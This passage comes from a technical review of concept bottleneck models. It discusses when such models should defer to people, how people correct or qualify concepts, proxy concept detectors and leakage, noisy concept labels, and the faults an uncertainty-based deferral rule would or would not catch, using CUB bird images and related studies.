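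In one published example, the system deferred five of the 112 concepts for a photograph of a sparrow partly covered by grass to a simulated human, whose answers corrected the species prediction. One of the five was about the bird's back, which is hardly visible. A simulated human can still answer such a question correctly, but a real person looking at the photograph might not.

### When people choose what to correct

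A simpler alternative is to show people all the concepts and let them decide which to change. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested this in two studies with 705 people in total. Participants judged whether emails were fraudulent, or which of two sparrow species a photograph showed. Each CBM used six concepts and predicted the correct label for eight of the ten items each person saw.

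| Task | Changed wrong concepts | Changed right concepts | Accuracy with a change | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 22% | 9% | 82% | 83% |
| Sparrows | 33% | 5% | 88% | 79% |

Participants noticed some errors but left most wrong concepts unchanged, and about a third of participants never changed any concept. Changing a yes-or-no concept either corrects an error or introduces one. At the rates in the table, people correct more errors than they introduce only if more than 29% of the email concepts, or 13% of the sparrow concepts, are wrong to begin with. Participants made an average of 6.87 changes among the 60 email concepts they saw and 9.62 among the 60 sparrow concepts. If each change was to a different concept, about 19% of the email concepts and 39% of the sparrow concepts were wrong. Participants would then have introduced more errors than they corrected in the emails,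 but not in the sparrows, which is consistent with the accuracies.

The nine-point difference for sparrows overstates the benefit, because people chose when to intervene. Participants randomly assigned to the version with editable concepts were right 83% of the time, compared with 82% for those with fixed concepts and 79% for those who saw only the predicted label. These differences were not significant. Bogani and colleagues used only photographs in which all six concepts were visible, so people never had to judge a hidden part.

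### When the person is unsure

Real people also need a way to express doubt. For CUB-S, the relabelled bird images from the first section, Collins and colleagues built an interface that shows a photograph and one group of concepts, such as the possible colours of the back. People select each value they find plausible and drag a bar to set its probability. The 89 participants each labelled all 28 groups for two photographs, which gave 4,984 sets of probabilities.

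Most participants were reasonably calibrated, but a few were very poorly calibrated. The participants' average expected calibration error (ECE) is misleadingly low because they correctly gave zero to many rare values, such as purple. They generally gave probabilities that were too low for unlikely values and too high for likely ones, often rounding to 0 or 100. Collins and colleagues treated the average annotation for the species as correct, so some of the measured error may come from people accurately describing an unusual bird or a hidden part.

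Coarser answers are easier to collect but harder to use. The original CUB annotators could mark a judgement as "probably", and label accuracy after intervention changed noticeably with the probability Collins and colleagues assigned to that word. It also mattered whether they spread the remaining probability over every value in a group or only a few. The second option suits an annotator who is unsure whether a beak is dagger-shaped or pointed but certain that it is not rounded.

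Training on uncertain concept labels helped models handle uncertain interventions, even when training and use involved different amounts of uncertainty, but too much uncertainty in the labels made the models worse. With the detailed answers in CUB-S, such training recovered only part of the lost performance, and some interventions turned a correct species prediction into a wrong one. Wrong labels are a separate problem from uncertain ones. *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* found that even moderate noise in the training labels harms accuracy, interpretability and the benefit of intervention.

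Part of the problem is that an intervention overwrites the model's probability, even when the person is unsure or often wrong. A system could instead combine the model's probability with the person's answer. Suppose the model gives "black legs" a calibrated probability of 0.9, and a person who is right 80% of the time says the legs are not black. By Bayes' rule, the odds fall from 9 to 9 × 0.2/0.8 = 2.25, so the probability becomes 0.69 instead of 0. This calculation assumes that the person's errors are unrelated to the model's, but the camera-trap results make this doubtful. If the person and the model tend to make mistakes on the same photographs, the combined probability will be too extreme whenever they agree.

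### What to send with a deferred case

What the system tells a person about a deferred case may change how they judge it. In the camera-trap study, Bondi and colleagues varied whether people were told that the model had deferred and whether they saw its prediction. Accuracy was 58.4% when people were told neither and 61.9% when they were told only of the deferral, perhaps because they looked more carefully. Showing the prediction lowered accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%, averaged across people who were and weren't told of the deferral. On images the model had got wrong, people who saw only its prediction did worse than guessing, with 41.9% accuracy.

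The researchers chose the images so that the model was wrong on half of them, and they do not expect the exact pattern to hold for other datasets. Concepts may also make a wrong prediction less misleading. In the study by Bogani and colleagues, when the CBM misclassified an email, people who saw the model's concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only its label.

Neither study told people how certain each concept was. *Tell Me How Sure You Are* tested the effect of giving this information to three language models instead. The models had to classify an image from a written list of its attributes, without seeing the image or being trained for the task. Each model got the same list twice, once with the certainty of every attribute and once without.

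The certainty came from a different source in each dataset. For CUB, it was the original annotators' ratings of how certain they were. For SUN, a collection of scenes such as parks and supermarkets, it was a vision model's score for how well each attribute matched the image. For Derm7pt, it was the confidence of classifiers trained to detect seven skin findings. The table shows macro-F1, the average F1 score over classes, without and with certainty.

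| Dataset | Qwen3-32B | Llama-3.1-8B | Phi-4-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, 7 species | 46.8% → 54.2% | 57.7% → 63.7% | 69.2% → 73.9% |
| SUN, 4 scenes | 60.7% → 86.8% | 86.5% → 92.4% | 81.8% → 88.4% |
| Derm7pt, malignant or not | 50.5% → 59.6% | 60.1% → 63.0% | 54.4% → 54.7% |

All nine results improved, though one only slightly. Two models that also received the image gained much less on CUB, between −0.1 and 2.1 points. These two are more comparable to a person who has the photograph. All five models are fairly small, so the gains may not hold for the strongest current ones.

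A control experiment on SUN shows that the scores must belong to the right attributes. The researchers put the attributes in random order and gave each its own score, another attribute's score, or none.

| Model | No scores | Correct scores | Shuffled scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 39.0% | 65.6% | 46.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.3% | 68.0% | 54.0% |
| Phi-4-14B | 38.5% | 64.4% | 46.9% |

The order of the list seems to matter as much as the scores. In the main test, which apparently listed the attributes from highest to lowest score, the same models reached 60.7%, 86.5% and 81.8% without seeing any scores. For two of the three models, sorting the list helped more than adding correct scores to a randomly ordered list.

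When the system defers on a bird photograph, these results suggest telling the person who receives it that the system has deferred, listing the concepts from most to least certain with their scores, and withholding the guessed species at first. It remains to be tested whether people benefit from the scores as language models do.

Certainty that helps a recipient may not be a good signal for when to defer. The researchers tried to use the attributes' certainty to predict whether the final answer was correct. This worked well on SUN (AUC 0.80 to 0.82) and moderately on Derm7pt (0.63 to 0.65). On CUB, the annotators' own certainty predicted correctness barely better than chance for one model (0.56) and no better than chance for another (0.47).

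The recipient's confidence is also an unreliable substitute. On Derm7pt, adding certainty corrected some wrong answers, but the entropy of the recipient's prediction rose slightly on average in those cases. A system that passed cases to a second recipient whenever the first recipient's prediction had high entropy could therefore pass on some of the cases that adding certainty had corrected.

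## Concept detectors that respond to the wrong evidence

All the deferral rules so far rely on the concept predictor's output, and a concept predictor can be confident for the wrong reason. Suppose that nearly every species with a white chest in the training photographs also has a white tail. A network can then learn to predict "white tail" from the chest. It will be confident and right on familiar birds, but it will predict a white tail just as confidently for a bird with a white chest and a black tail, so no uncertainty threshold will catch the error.

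Correlated concepts make such proxies easy to find. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* proves a bound on the error of a predictor that uses only other concepts. If s of these concepts each apply in a share β of images and, when they apply, indicate the right value with probability 1 − α, the error is at most α + (1 − β)^s. With ten such concepts, α = 5% and β = 30%, the bound is 0.05 + 0.7¹⁰ = 0.078, so the tail predictor could be right on 92% of images without using the tail. The formula applies only when the concepts occur independently, since ten that always appear together help no more than one.

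### Hiding the part

The same study, from 2024, measured how much concept probabilities change when a black mask covers the relevant part of the image, and when it covers an unrelated part. If a predictor uses the right evidence, its probabilities should change a lot with the first mask and hardly at all with the second. The study used CUB and COCO, a collection of everyday scenes in which the concepts are objects such as bowls and spoons.

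| Model | CUB, relevant part | CUB, unrelated part | COCO, relevant object | COCO, unrelated object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 0.113 | 0.107 | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| CEM | 0.035 | 0.034 | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| ProbCBM | 0.008 | 0.007 | 0.024 | 0.008 |

On CUB, predictions changed by almost the same amount whichever part the mask covered. The changes were small partly because most concepts are absent, and a prediction that a red tail is absent need not change when the tail is hidden. A second test partly avoids this problem by using only tail predictions with at least 75% confidence. These should have moved towards 50% once the tail was hidden, but even masks with a radius of 30% of the image width changed them little.

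The study recommends CEMs and ProbCBMs because they did better in another test, in which an algorithm searched for changes outside the relevant region that would alter the prediction. The masking results matter more for deferral, and in those ProbCBM barely responds to any masking on CUB. Its separate variance might still rise when a part is hidden, but the occlusion studies described earlier gave conflicting results on this.

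Saralajew and colleagues blurred a part only when its concept was present. Blurring the relevant part lowered a CEM's concept probability by 0.034 on average, and a random blur lowered it by about half as much. The predicted species still changed in 19.4% of cases, so someone reading the concepts would often see nearly the same list next to a different species.

To find out where the evidence comes from, they also built a model that computes each concept score from a single 33 × 33 pixel patch. When they trained it on CUB's shared species labels, the strongest patch was near the head for 80% of head concepts, but near the body for only 18% of body concepts. Body, wing and tail concepts mostly relied on the head, which is a good indicator of species. Training on the original per-image labels reduced the problem but didn't solve it. The figures were then 59% for the head and 46% for the body,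 but only 8% for the tail and 4% for the legs.

### Changing the part

Masking part of an image shows whether a prediction depends on that part, but it also makes the image look odd. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) instead changes one attribute of a bird and keeps the rest, for example by giving a blue jay a yellow crown. Image generators tend to draw an ordinary blue jay when given such a prompt, so the researchers generated two images in parallel from the same random noise, one of the blue jay and one of a bird for which a yellow crown is easy to draw. Early in the process, they averaged the two wherever the generator's predictions were similar, and then let them diverge.

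A vision-language model discarded images without the requested attribute, and people checked samples of the rest. The final benchmark has 38,400 images covering 33 species and 32 new attributes. The table shows results for the 17 attributes that are also among the usual 112 CUB concepts.

| Model | Accuracy on CUB photographs | New attribute detected | Old attribute no longer reported |
|---|---|---|---|
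| CBM, independent | 95.9% | 40.8% | 51.6% |
| CBM, joint | 96.1% | 34.3% | 54.0% |
| CBM, independent, per-image labels | 81.6% | 32.8% | 73.6% |
| Separate network per concept | 78.3% | 0.4% | 100% |
| CEM | 77.9% | 45.7% | 87.2% |
| People | 79.4% | 94.0% | 96.8% |

The fall from 95.9% to 40.8% overstates the effect, because the first figure includes many absent concepts, which are easy to get right. The separate networks hardly ever predict "present", yet they still reach 78.3% accuracy on CUB. A better comparison is between the old and new attributes within the altered images. The independent CBM marked the removed attribute as present in 48.4% of cases and the visible new one in only 40.8%. For the joint CBM, the figures were 46.0% and 34.3%.

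The CEM seems much better, but on CUB photographs it is no more accurate than the networks that nearly always predict "absent". The CEM of Saralajew and colleagues reached about 95% concept accuracy, so the one in this comparison may have been poorly trained or scored differently.

The artificial look of the images is unlikely to explain the failures, because Bader and colleagues chose species for which an ordinary bird classifier recognised every unaltered generated image in a sample of 20. Large image–text models such as CLIP also detected the new attribute in at most 46.8% of cases when choosing among the options for that body part, compared with 92.4% for people.

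These results are based on yes-or-no predictions, so they do not show how confident the wrong ones were. If most of the wrong predictions had probabilities near 0.5, a deferral rule would have deferred on them. Rerunning the benchmark and measuring selective accuracy at several answer rates would show whether deferral avoids these errors.

### Leakage that accuracy hides

A proxy can reproduce the concept label perfectly. With leakage, the concept scores also carry extra information about the task label, and the system's accuracy can depend on that information.

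Saralajew and colleagues estimated how much of CBMs' accuracy on CUB the concepts can explain. A classifier given the original per-image annotations classified species correctly only 37.5% of the time, although CBMs usually exceed 70%. The annotations are noisy, so 37.5% is not a strict limit. But when the concept predictors saw only small patches instead of whole images, the species accuracy achievable from their scores fell from 72% to 43%. Joint training of the patch model raised species accuracy to 55% but lowered concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%, so the label loss was changing the concept scores.

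The CEM's internal concept vectors predicted species much better than its concept scores did. Trained on per-image labels, the CEM itself reached 67.5% accuracy. A linear classifier reached 68.6% from the vectors but only 52.2% from the scores. A deferral rule that uses only the scores cannot detect uncertainty in the vectors.

*Measuring What Matters* describes a test that rounds each concept probability to 0 or 1 and needs no human input. If the model gives "knees" 0.62 and "pointed feet" 0.58, both become 1. Rounding changes no concept decision, so a large drop in label accuracy shows that the label predictor relies on the exact probabilities. Some of that reliance can be legitimate, because rounding 0.58 to 1 discards the model's uncertainty. On the robot task, the models whose concepts came from automated pipelines lost about as much accuracy from rounding as they did when the researchers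 inserted the true concept values. For a CBM with concepts labelled by CLIP, correcting every concept lowered label accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%, so asking a human to confirm concepts would have made this system less accurate.

Two other papers propose numerical leakage scores. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) computes average scores for the two kinds of leakage defined in the first section, task leakage and leakage between concepts. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) ranks the concepts from least to most correlated with the label and measures how far predicted concepts outperform true ones at predicting the label. Neither approach would detect the chest-for-tail proxy on CUB. If a tail score exactly matches the species' tail label, it contains the same information as that tail label, whichever part of the bird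 the score came from.

### Treating misalignment as uncertainty

In June 2026, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez proposed treating a mismatch between a concept score and its intended meaning as a form of uncertainty. To measure it for a whole model, they train several CBMs with the same concepts, then connect the concept predictor of one to the label predictor of another. If scores for concepts such as "grey legs" mean the same thing in both CBMs, accuracy should hardly change.

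They tested this on simple drawings of coloured shapes, with five possible labels and ten concepts. They used three values of λ, the weight on the concept loss in joint training.

| λ | Accuracy with own label predictor | Accuracy after swapping | Concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 98.5% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 26.1% | 56.6% |
| 0.01 | 99.6% | 20.5% | 51.6% |

At the lowest weight, each model encodes information in its concept scores in its own way. It still solves the task, but the scores are about as accurate as random guessing, and another model's label predictor does no better than chance with them. Training each concept predictor with five label predictors at once, while randomly hiding a fifth of the concepts from each, raised accuracy after swapping from 26.1% to 48.6% at λ = 0.1.

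On CUB with λ = 1, swapping lowered accuracy only from 70.7% to 70.2%, and Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez conclude that concept detection there is mostly reliable. That seems too generous given the localisation results and *SUB*. The swap test detects codes private to one network but misses a proxy that all the networks share. If five networks trained on the same labels all learn to infer the tail from the head, their scores agree and their parts are interchangeable, although none of them uses the tail.

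For single photographs, the measure is the epistemic part of the ensemble's entropy, as defined in the first section. In one example, five concept predictors gave probabilities of 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99 for "grey legs" in a photograph of a groove-billed ani. The total uncertainty is almost 1 bit, of which 0.68 bits come from disagreement among the predictors. The system misidentified the bird as a shiny cowbird, another dark species. Fixing the leg score at its average in all five models reduced their disagreement about the species more than fixing almost any other concept in the experiment. A system could use this calculation to choose which concept to ask a human about.

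Four of the five predictors were almost certain about the legs, two in each direction, so their disagreement shows a doubt that would not be visible from most of the models alone. The simple average of 0.52 also shows it. Across the test set, disagreement about the species was a useful signal, with a rank correlation of −0.46 with being correct, where a perfect ordering would reach about −0.72 at this accuracy. The study does not compare disagreement with the confidence of one model or of the averaged ensemble, so it is unclear how many errors disagreement catches that ordinary confidence misses.

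### Faulty concept labels

Wrong training labels can also teach a model the wrong meaning of a concept. *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* flipped concept labels at random. On CUB, a dataset of bird images, accuracy at predicting the species fell from 74.3% to 50.3% when 20% of the concept labels were flipped, and to 4.0% when 40% were. Flipping species labels reduced this accuracy far less.

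The harm was concentrated in about 23% of the concepts. With 20% of labels flipped, accuracy was 66% on these concepts and 99% on the others. The study's explanation for their vulnerability is semantic ambiguity, but they may also just be the concepts that a given species has. An average species has about a fifth of the concepts, and a model that falls back on the more common answer, "absent", when its prediction is uncertain would get exactly those wrong.

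The vulnerable concepts tended to have high entropy, so entropy is a reasonable guide to which concepts to correct. With 20% of labels flipped, correcting the five most uncertain concepts per image raised label accuracy from 50.3% to 71.2%, compared with 56.2% for five chosen at random. Correcting ten raised it to 82.0%, compared with 62.1% at random. Training with sharpness-aware minimisation, which favours parameters whose loss stays low when they change slightly, raised accuracy after ten entropy-guided corrections to 85.1%.

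With 40% of labels flipped, ten entropy-guided concept corrections brought accuracy to only 10.7%, and correcting all 112 concepts brought it to 53.1%. The label predictor itself had learned the wrong relations between concepts and labels, so a system in this state should defer whole cases to a person instead of asking about individual concepts.

Random flips are a favourable test for entropy. If a concept is always present in similar images and 20% of its labels are flipped, the loss is lowest at a probability of 0.8 instead of 1, which raises the entropy from 0 to 0.72 bits. But if every crow photograph has the same wrong leg label, the loss is lowest when the model predicts the wrong label with full confidence, so the entropy stays at 0. Real errors are often consistent like this, for example when annotators share a misunderstanding or a majority vote overrides what a photograph shows.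 *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* simulated real errors somewhat more closely by flipping labels more often where annotators had been less sure, and its training loss raised a CBM's label accuracy from 73.3% to 79.3%.

### Filtering labels from a language model

Labels from automated pipelines are cheaper than human ones, but some describe things that are not in the image. Li and Huai (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, use conformal prediction to choose which ones to keep. Their method, ULCBM, works as follows:

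1. GPT-3 lists typical visual features of each class.
2. For each training image, an object detector looks for the features of the image's true class and returns boxes with confidence scores.
3. The method keeps every concept whose confidence is at least 1 − λ, where λ is one threshold parameter for the whole dataset.
4. Three losses rate the kept set. They measure how well it matches the image relative to the concepts of other classes, how fully it covers the class's feature list, and how varied it is.
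5. On held-out images, the method finds the smallest λ at which each average loss is below its target α by a small margin, (1 − α)/N for N images. It then uses the largest of the three values.

If a new image is exchangeable with the held-out ones, its expected losses stay below the targets, provided that some threshold can meet them. This doesn't guarantee that a kept concept is really in the image. All three losses fall or stay the same whenever the set grows, so keeping a false "yellow eyes" never makes the targets harder to meet. The method removes doubtful concepts by preferring the smallest sufficient λ and relying on the detector's confidence. If the detector confidently draws a box around hidden legs because crows have legs, the label stays.

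The published check of the guarantee is also weak, because Li and Huai describe measuring the losses on the same held-out images they used to set the threshold, which ensures that those losses are below target. The classification results are more informative. On CUB, ULCBM reached 75.5% accuracy, against 74.4% for the better of two earlier methods that use language models. Accuracy on the worst class was 25.0% instead of 20.0%. This gain came from pasting image patches of rare concepts into additional training images.

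ULCBM estimates uncertainty only for its training labels. It labels the concepts it keeps 1 and the rest 0, so a feature that the detector found with moderate confidence can be labeled absent. The trained CBM then returns ordinary concept probabilities, and a system that uses them to decide when to defer would still have to check whether they are reliable.

### Which faults a deferral rule would notice

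Whether a fault raises the uncertainty score depends mostly on whether it is random or consistent, and on whether separately trained models share it.

| Fault | One model's concept probability | Disagreement between models | Check that reveals it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random label errors | Closer to 0.5 | Often some | Entropy, if calibrated |
| The same wrong label throughout a class | Confident | Low | New labels for a sample of images |
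| Private code from joint training | Can be confident | High | Swapping parts, or rounding the concept scores |
| Proxy that all models learn | Confident | Low | Hiding or changing the part |

Before deployment, a developer can test for proxies with the threshold the system will use. The developer selects held-out photographs in which the tail is visible and the system would accept its tail prediction without deferring to a person, then blurs the tail in one copy of each and a patch of the same size elsewhere in another. If 90 of 100 accepted predictions still pass the threshold with the tail blurred, the system will rarely defer when a tail is hidden. The published tests report average changes in probability, which do not show this directly.

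Some predictors will pass this test because they react to any blur on the bird, so a second set of images should show birds that look unusual for their species. *SUB* provides such images for 17 CUB concepts. For other concepts, the set can include young birds and birds with unusual plumage. It can also include CUB photographs where an annotator was "definite" about an attribute that contradicts the species label, although some of those annotations are wrong. The evaluation should report selective accuracy on these images alone, because they are too rare in an ordinary test set to affect the average.

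If a concept detector responds to the wrong evidence, lowering its threshold will not help, because its wrong predictions are as confident as its right ones. The system can instead ask a human about that concept every time, or leave the concept out. If the score comes from another part of the bird, the system should not count the concept as separate support for the species.
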